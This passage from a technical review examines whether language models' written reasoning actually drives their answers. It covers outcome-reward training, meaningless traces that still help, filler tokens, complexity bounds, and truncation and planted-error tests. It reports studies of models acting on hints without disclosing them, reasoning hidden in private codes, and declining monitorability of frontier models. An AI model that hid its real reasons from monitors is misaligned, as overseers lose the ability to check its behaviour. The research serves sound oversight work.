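One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and applies that weight to every token in the attempt. Here are four made-up attempts at 204 + 443:

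| Written steps | Answer | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604, 644, 647 | 647 | 1 | +1 |
| 704, 744, 747 | 647 | 1 | +1 |
| 604, 644, 647 | 637 | 0 | −1 |
| 704, 744, 747 | 747 | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the second attempt as strongly as the first, even though the model's answer didn't depend on its written steps. It discourages the fourth attempt, where the answer followed from the steps but was wrong. Attempts like the second need not be rare. In Bao and colleagues' addition task, most of GPT-3.5-turbo's incorrect workings were followed by correct sums, and an outcome reward would reinforce all of those attempts.

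The reward favours using the text when the text helps. Suppose a model gets a problem right with probability a when it relies on its steps and with probability b when it bypasses them. Relying on the steps then earns a − b more reward on average. If the problem is too hard for a single forward pass, b is close to zero and training should strengthen the link between text and answer. If a and b are equal, the reward favours neither, and if the steps often contain mistakes, bypassing them may earn more. Even when relying on the steps earns much more, they need not mean what a reader thinks they mean, because a code that only the network can use would earn the same reward.

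### Meaningless steps that still help

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether reasoning text has to be meaningful to be useful. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model writes a trace, which is a record of the steps of the search algorithm A*. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each line of the trace records one operation on one cell, so a program can check the whole trace, which nobody can do for reasoning in ordinary language.

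Each model trained on 500,000 mazes. Some models were given only the solutions, some were also given the correct traces, and some were given "swapped" traces, each belonging to a different maze. The researchers mainly used branching mazes without loops and grids with randomly placed walls. They also tested the models on cave-like mazes, which were not in any model's training data.

| Training data | Trained and tested on branching mazes | Trained and tested on random walls | Trained on branching mazes, tested on caves |
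|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | Not reported | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 89.1% | 11.7% |

Training on the swapped traces helped about as much as training on the correct ones for branching mazes, and much more for mazes with random walls. Because the researchers shuffled them at random, the swapped traces contain no information about the maze in the question. A model that imitates them learns to write text unrelated to its problem, and none of the traces it wrote were valid. The model must therefore have found the correct path without using the content of the steps.

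It is less clear why such text helps. Writing it gives the network more forward passes before it has to answer, and some models can use even meaningless filler tokens in this way. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text helps because the training traces are consistent with one another. In a smaller data set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as they swapped a larger proportion of the traces.

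The experiment shows that a model can succeed at this task without meaningful steps, but such steps may still have an effect in the models that write them. The researchers did not test this, because they changed the training data and never altered a trace that a model was using. The models trained on correct traces also followed the algorithm fairly well on familiar mazes. On branching mazes, 97.7% of correct paths came with a fully valid trace, even though a single illegal operation makes a trace invalid. In a separate test with a smaller training set, that share fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

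Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO to these models, rewarding only the solution. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These figures imply that the improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces, which rose from about 11% of all mazes to 50%, while correct paths with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%.

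For branching mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and the share of valid traces rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. The same kind of reward therefore had opposite effects on the share of valid traces in two similar models. One would expect this from a reward that doesn't depend on the steps, but two models are too few to show why the share rose in one and fell in the other.

### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

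When a model reasons in ordinary language, researchers can't check every step against an algorithm, so they plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the reasoning text acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate modestly at first, but the rate then levelled off.

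In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on outcome rewards, reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, but its text mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. So training can change what a model does without a matching change in what it writes. Like the other hint experiments, this one tests whether the text accurately reports the hints' influence, and the hints may still have influenced the model's answers through the text.

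In March 2026, Young repeated the test on twelve open reasoning models with 498 questions. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested wrong option after seeing it. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that add text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged depending on the hint.

| Content of the hint | Disclosed when influential |
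|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this option | 77.7% |
| This option comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, well below V3.2-Speciale. Young attributes such differences to training, but the models also differ in architecture and data, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of training matters.

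DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. The judging method alone makes a large difference. A second method, which first searched for keywords and passed only unclear cases to other models, averaged 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge, probably because a model can mention the professor without stating that it followed the advice. Young considers the model ranking stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first.

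The reasoning text acknowledged hints far more often than the final response did. In a companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), among cases where a hint influenced the model, only the reasoning acknowledged it in 55.4%, and neither the reasoning nor the response did in 11.8%. Preference training on responses might explain the gap, or the responses may have been too short to mention the hint.

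### Are reasoning models worse than their predecessors?

In one comparison, models trained for reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers more often than ordinary models did, so their low disclosure rates do not show that this training made disclosure worse. *Inference-Time-Compute* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with six ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, QwQ mentioned it in 52% of cases and Gemini in 47%, against 13% for the best ordinary model. When the answer changed because black squares marked the right options in the examples, QwQ mentioned the squares in 17% of cases and Gemini in 28%, against 3%.

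The reasoning models wrote two to five times as much as the ordinary models, which could by itself explain why they mentioned the cues more often. Chua and Evans checked this with a score that also penalises mentions of cues that had not changed the answer, and the reasoning models still scored clearly higher. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not significantly help. No model did well with every cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models almost never wrote that this question had prompted them to change their answer.

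Neither developer had published how it trained its reasoning model, so the advantage can't be credited specifically to outcome rewards. Chua and Evans suggest that it may come from the models' habit of backtracking and expressing doubt, or from weaker pressure to be brief. In their tests, models changed their answers by chance in about 1–5% of cases, so in any experiment of this kind, some apparently undisclosed influences are random changes.

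Studies disagree about how reinforcement learning affects written reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models that read both images and text, and found that rewarding accuracy often made the reasoning less consistent with the answer. In *FaithRL* (2026), standard reinforcement learning did not meaningfully increase the share of steps that the evidence supported. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of training on checkable answers, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. These studies measure different things, and text can become more useful for catching misbehaviour while more of its steps lack support.

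Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning text. A model with more control could keep a reason out of the text while still acting on it. They found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite for two families of open models, whose control over their reasoning fell quickly with more post-training. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the details of the training, but together they show that more reinforcement learning does not always bring more control.

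Wang and colleagues call controllability and reasoning without text imperfect proxies, and expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Direct measurements now support this expectation. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models, and the UK AI Security Institute describes a similar decline in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Pretraining, architecture or reinforcement learning could have caused these declines. Comparing finished models can't show which, because developers change all three from one model to the next.

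## When does a model need its written steps?

An outcome reward most clearly favours using the written steps when the network can't solve a problem in a single forward pass. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, explains why such problems exist and how writing tokens helps the network solve them.

### How writing adds depth

In a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. A hidden state at layer 10, for example, depends on layer 9 states at its own position and earlier ones. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so a calculation inside one pass can have at most 42 sequential stages. A longer prompt lets the network process more positions in parallel, but doesn't add stages.

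In a standard transformer, each token the model writes becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass, and nothing else carries a result back to that layer. If Gemma writes forty tokens before its answer, it makes 41 passes through 42 layers, so up to 1,722 layers can act one after another. Stored hidden states may hold more information than the words do, but they can't supply this extra depth, because a state at layer 30 can influence only the layers above it.

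Whether a problem needs many stages depends on its structure. Adding a long list of numbers doesn't need many, because the order is irrelevant and a network can total them in parallel. Order does matter when tracking five cups through a list of instructions that each rearrange them. Some of this work can also happen in parallel, by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one remains. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, from ten for 1,024 instructions to eleven for 2,048, while the network's number of layers stays the same.

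This is only an intuition, because a network might find a quicker method than merging pairs. The formal version uses a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The cup problem is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of n. Researchers widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller but have not proved it.

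Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
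| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few steps therefore add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number would help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. At each step, it writes the value of one gate. For example, to compute "x₂ and not x₁", it first writes the value of "not x₁". In the next pass, attention retrieves that token and x₂, and the feed-forward block computes AND. The text stores each intermediate value for later gates to use.

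Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models with a chain of thought did better, but their training data also contained the partial results. To test whether this extra information explained the advantage, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same partial results at each position of the input, without writing them down as new tokens. Those models didn't solve the task well either, so the advantage came from feeding the results back in.

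### What the theorems leave open

The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also idealises the network. For example, each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects and gives the others none.

The negative results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show whether a model needs written steps for a particular sum such as 204 + 443. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much small networks could do without written steps on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible rearrangements. A network with two layers could track lists of up to about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

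He and colleagues also proved results about any transformer that someone has already trained, by whatever method. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces the reasoning text with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. So

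loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with the text − ceiling

For the problem with 60 rearrangements, a transformer that doesn't write out partial results can do no better than chance on long lists, which is 1/60 or about 1.7%. This too assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write each partial result got every list right up to a length of 128. When they replaced the text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

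This limits the training pressures described earlier, because a reward that ignores the written steps can't teach a network to skip them if no setting of its weights would let it solve the task without them. He and colleagues trained some of these models further on lists of 32 rearrangements, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The models then scored 71–80% with their written steps and at most 1.9% without them.

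A second theorem bears on whether steps affect later steps. Suppose a fixed-depth procedure tries to imitate the model's reasoning texts, and let η be the average distance between its texts and the model's, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Then

accuracy with the text − ceiling ≤ η

The accuracy is 100% and the ceiling is 1.7%, so η is at least 0.98. This means that almost nothing the model writes could have come from a procedure that produces all the tokens in a few parallel rounds. Later tokens must build on earlier ones, over a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem.

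This is the nearest thing to a theoretical guarantee that written steps have effects, but it is much weaker than causal faithfulness. It applies to the text as a whole, so a model could write ten sentences that don't affect its answer for every one that does. It also doesn't require the text to be readable, as He and colleagues point out. A model could number the 60 arrangements in a private order and write only those numbers, or shift every value as in the Catalan example.

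A model's failure without text doesn't prove that a task is serial, either. He et al. gave Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With written steps, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler or no text, no model exceeded 3%. But the models did equally badly without text on two related tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. They needed text for those two tasks because they had not learned the shorter method in training.

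*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) offers a statistical reason why text might help on such tasks. The number of prompt examples a simple learner needs to pick out the right answer grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right result and that of its nearest rival. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible results each, and each step in the examples is correct 90% of the time. The gap is 0.8 for one step but 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 for the final result. A learner shown only final results would therefore need over fifty times as many examples as one shown a single step. If all ten steps follow the same rule, each worked example also shows that rule ten times.

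### Dots in place of reasoning

A model may need to write tokens before it answers, even if those tokens don't need to mean anything. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, models that wrote traces unrelated to the maze they were given still found more correct paths than models that wrote no traces. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) isolated this effect by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots.

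The main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. Each item is a short string of digits, and items are added position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, the list 05, 75, 22, 13 contains such a triple, the last three items, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A list of n items has on the order of n³ triples to check, which is probably too many for a small transformer to handle in a single pass. But the checks don't depend on one another, so the model can divide them among the dots. It can add the first and second items at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether any other item cancels that sum. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

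Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve three-digit items, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. A model that answered immediately reached 66%, which is near chance for this data, even though it trained for five times as many steps. To test whether the model used the dots to compute its answer, they froze a trained model, gave it fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number.

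The table lists these results alongside those for He and colleagues' rearrangements and for a second task from the same researchers as the first, which involves counting pairs that cancel after a disguise is removed from the digits.

| Task | No text | Filler | Written intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, twelve items | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguised pairs | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| 128 rearrangements, one of 60 outcomes | About 1.7% | About 1.7% | 100% |

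Dots can replace the written results in the first two tasks because the network can do the parts of the work in parallel. They fail in the third because the experimenter chooses them in advance, so they can't carry a result from one pass to the next. Filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, and a transformer with any polynomial number of dots remains inside TC⁰.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. The successful 3SUM models trained on an equal mixture of dots and written reasoning. The written reasoning listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order, a parallel method that a model can also carry out using dots. Models trained on dots alone reached about 71% on lists of fourteen items, no better than models with neither dots nor written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on reasoning closer to the way people work, which checks one digit first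 and goes on to the next only for the triples that pass. In eight of nine runs, these models gained nothing from dots.

Most human reasoning is of that kind, which may be why the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. Later models might still be able to use it. The filler doesn't have to be dots. In the task with disguised pairs, it was a copy of the question, and in principle fluent sentences about something else would work as well. If accuracy fell whenever the text was missing, a reader could easily conclude that the model needed its reasoning, even if it needed only the extra tokens.

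### Hard questions and planted errors

To find out whether a model uses the content of its text, an experimenter has to change that content. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu altered one step and made the model continue from there. They compared results on GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which they call error propagation, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

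| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each of the three models followed more planted errors on the sets where it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors on all three sets. DeepSeek was also less accurate than Gemma on all three, yet it followed far fewer errors on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences between models. DeepSeek's figures come only from its longer texts, which makes them hard to compare directly with the others.

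The comparison across columns is flawed because both the questions and the planted errors differed. In GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operator. In the other two sets, they changed the argument, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or denying a fact. So they ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems as the difficult counterpart to GSM8K.

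| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Argument | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error misled Gemma more often on harder problems. In a regression on about 28,600 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of change for 0.8%. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered either. On the same task, adding one to a number and more than doubling it misled Gemma at rates within four percentage points of each other.

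The 0.8% understates how much the type of change can matter on a particular task. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number did far more damage than changing the argument (64.5% against 18.6%). On two other tasks from the same collection, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, changing a number did slightly less damage. The measure of difficulty was also only a ranking of the sets of questions, so it reflects any other differences between them. The comparison within MMLU is cleaner because every question has the same four-option format and received the same kinds of change. The rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts".

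That last figure suggests a cause other than serial computation. Remembering a fact doesn't take a long chain of operations, so extra depth shouldn't make much difference. More likely, a model that is unsure of a fact has little basis for rejecting a false statement in its own text. In multistep arithmetic, a wrong number may spread because the model can't redo the calculation in one pass. In both cases the error propagates and the answer depends on the written step, but only the arithmetic case shows that the text supplied computation the model would otherwise have lacked.

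Jia and Mu measured difficulty by the model's accuracy, so the pattern may reflect the model's competence as much as the task's complexity. They kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and on hard sets these are probably near the edge of its ability. They tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

The labels also need some care. The judge's instructions strongly affect how errors are split between ignored and corrected, but they don't change the rate of wrong answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the program sometimes marked a right answer wrong when it was a word or an option letter. In a random sample, two human annotators found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the benchmarks ranked in the same order but differed less.

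### Levels of necessity

Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a model needs its text to reach an answer, the text is a good place to look for the causes of the model's behaviour, because it can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. Bürger and colleagues reply that the text can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for every factor that influences the answer. They distinguish four levels, illustrated here with a medical diagnosis in which the patient's age affects the answer.

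| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The text may be unnecessary | The model could name the disease immediately |
| 1 | The model needs the text to reach the answer | It must first convert laboratory values to familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | The factor can't have its effect separately from the text | Age slightly biases many steps of the calculation |
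| 3.m | The factor needs at least m forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to it | The model must reason about age for m tokens |

The levels are cumulative, so a case that meets the condition for level 2 also meets the one for level 1. The 1% threshold described earlier is the test for level 1. To apply it, the researchers began the model's response with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability of the correct diagnosis. This test is good for ruling out that the model had settled on its answer in advance. It doesn't show whether the model needed the content of the text or only the extra forward passes, because a model that used its text the way Pfau and colleagues' models used dots would also pass.

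The thyroid diagnoses described earlier passed this test, but the text almost never gave the patient's sex or the thyroxine field as a reason. The same model, Qwen3-8B, also left out the influence of sex and age in a second task, where it chose among 48 illnesses based on an interview record. Another language model judged whether the text used each fact in its reasoning, and merely repeating the patient's details didn't count. Its judgments matched human labels in 93–95% of the cases the researchers checked.

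A simple explanation, possible at level 1, is that the model works through the difficult part in writing and adds the influence of sex at the end. The small direct effects reported earlier are evidence against this, so Bürger and colleagues place these cases at level 2 or higher.

They suggest several ways a factor could influence the reasoning as it is written without being mentioned. It might tilt many small word choices towards one diagnosis. The model might also reason about the factor internally without reporting it, or use it implicitly. For example, the normal range for a laboratory value can differ between men and women, so a model might compare the value with the range for the patient's sex and write only that the value is high. That statement is true and later steps depend on it, but it doesn't show that the same value might have been normal for a patient of the other sex.

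Nobody yet knows which of these happened, but the theory of depth makes the omission less surprising. A model needs written tokens to carry a result from one pass to the next, but they only have to contain the result. Comparing a number with one of two ranges probably takes a few layers, so the network can do it within a single pass and write down only the outcome. A cause has to appear separately in the text only if working out its effect takes more depth than one pass provides.

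Bürger and colleagues expect text to become a reliable guide at level 3.m when m is large enough. They consider the experiments of Emmons and colleagues, in which monitors caught nearly everything, a likely example of that level. Their definition allows exceptions, because a model could devote a hundred passes to a factor while writing unrelated words throughout. They tested only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it is also unknown which level a dangerous plan would reach.

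### A moving boundary

The tasks that require written steps change as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that frontier models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

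For Astra, then, many problems have dropped from level 1 to level 0, and a correct solution to one of them may be a rationalisation. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow any fixed network to solve serial problems up to some length. Adding layers raises that length, from 8 rearrangements to 110 in He and colleagues' small networks. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times per token, raise it too. The time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor measure of its serial depth. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because it requires searching among many ideas, which a network can do in parallel, or because it requires a theorem that the student has to rediscover and the network has memorised.

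The upper end of the range of problems that need written steps also rises as models improve. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, He and colleagues replaced the reasoning text of four open models with filler. The models still reached 13% to 33% accuracy, and the largest scored highest. But the reasoning text raised each model's accuracy by a similar amount, 52 to 60 percentage points, because the larger models also solved more problems with text. A stronger model can solve problems without text that its predecessor had to write out, but it needs text for problems that its predecessor couldn't solve at all. Gemma's dependence on written steps in multistep arithmetic therefore doesn't show whether Astra needs any for the same sums.

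## What happens to the answer when a written step is removed or changed?

Researchers can't determine from theory whether a particular model uses its written steps on a particular kind of question, so they change the text and compare the answers. Early experiments tested whether the text as a whole affected the answer. Later ones estimate the effect of a single step, and some recent ones use edits that imply exactly one correct new answer.

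### Cutting the text short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 of the model's reasoning texts, which averaged four sentences, and tried four kinds of change.

In the truncation test, the model receives none of its written reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and gives an answer each time. If it already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences didn't change that answer. The share of answers that match the final one is plotted against the share of text kept, giving a curve that ends at 100%. The score is the area above this curve. For example, if a four-sentence text gives matches of 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% with zero to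 four sentences kept, and straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.65 and the score is 0.35. A model whose text never changes its answer scores zero.

To test the effect of mistakes, researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, then let the original model continue from there. One question concerned a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chosen 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

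| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
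| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How much the reasoning influenced the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one point but had the second-highest influence scores. On HellaSwag, it changed a fair number of answers and lowered accuracy overall.

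The mistake scores are higher than the truncation scores on every set. A likely reason is that a wrong sentence supports a different answer, while a missing one only removes support for the original. But random sampling probably caused some of the changes in the mistake test, since the model sometimes reaches a different answer when it rewrites the rest of a text, even without a planted mistake.

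The other two tests checked whether the text might help for reasons other than its content. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave no higher accuracy than leaving it out, which fits the later finding by Pfau and colleagues that models need special training to use dots. Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each text without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from the reworded version. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the original model was probably not relying on a code hidden in its choice of words. This test could miss a code in the numbers, as in the Catalan example, because a careful paraphrase would keep the numbers the same.

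Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also used truncation, but with finer measurements. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, they measured the probability that several families of reasoning models gave each answer at the end of every step. The models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the text ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the texts by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

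Cutting the text after the first step removes the later steps, so even with finer measurement, this kind of test can't show whether the first step affects the second. The test also can't show how much the model relies on the calculation when the whole text is present. The last line often states the answer, and Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that much of the damage from altered text can come from that line.

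### Do larger models rely less on their text?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed answers less often in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

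Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Llama 2 models also changed their answers less as they grew. The smallest Pythia models rarely changed their answers either, but mostly because they favoured particular letters whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning and measured how often the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided the original measure by that rate:

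corrected score = share of same answers with and without text / share of same letters after shuffling

A high score is meant to show that the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. After the correction, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that the metric measures faithfulness at all.

Some of that correlation comes from the formula itself. On questions with four options, a model that always chooses A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always finds the right option, with or without reasoning, scores 1/0.25 = 4, because shuffling leaves the right option under its old letter only a quarter of the time. So the correction raises the scores of accurate models in particular. There is a simpler reason to doubt the original measure. Like question-only accuracy, it shows whether the model needs the text but does not show whether the model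 uses the text when it is there.

### Removing one sentence

A more direct test removes a single sentence and leaves the rest of the text alone, which usually has little effect on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of cases no change to a single step mattered much, even when the step was important, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. In the running example, a model that loses the step 604 + 40 = 644 can still read 647 from the next line.

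Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the test to 16 models, including closed ones that few other studies cover. On GSM8K word problems, removing a sentence from the reasoning changed the answer 4.8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The high percentages would be inflated if the program that read the answers failed on some of the altered texts and counted those as changed answers. It probably failed on many answers elsewhere in the same study, where Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% right on a sentiment task when it answered without reasoning. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%.

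One of Basu and Chakraborty's smaller experiments compares two prompts on the same model and task, so this problem is less likely to distort it. One prompt asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary and what would change without it. With this prompt, the average text grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, but the share of removals that changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The prompt made the model write more about the importance of its steps without making it rely on them noticeably more, though the test covered only 100 sentiment questions.

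### Writing the text again from one point

If a model can recover from a missing sentence, an experimenter needs to know what it would have written instead. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found this out by resampling, which means having the model write the rest of the text again many times. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one text that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The texts averaged 144 sentences.

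In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It wrote that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to 19.

To measure the effect of sentence 13, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. From the second group they used only the continuations whose replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning. If p is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and p′ the distribution with a different one, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

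importance = Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a) / p(a)), summed over all answers a

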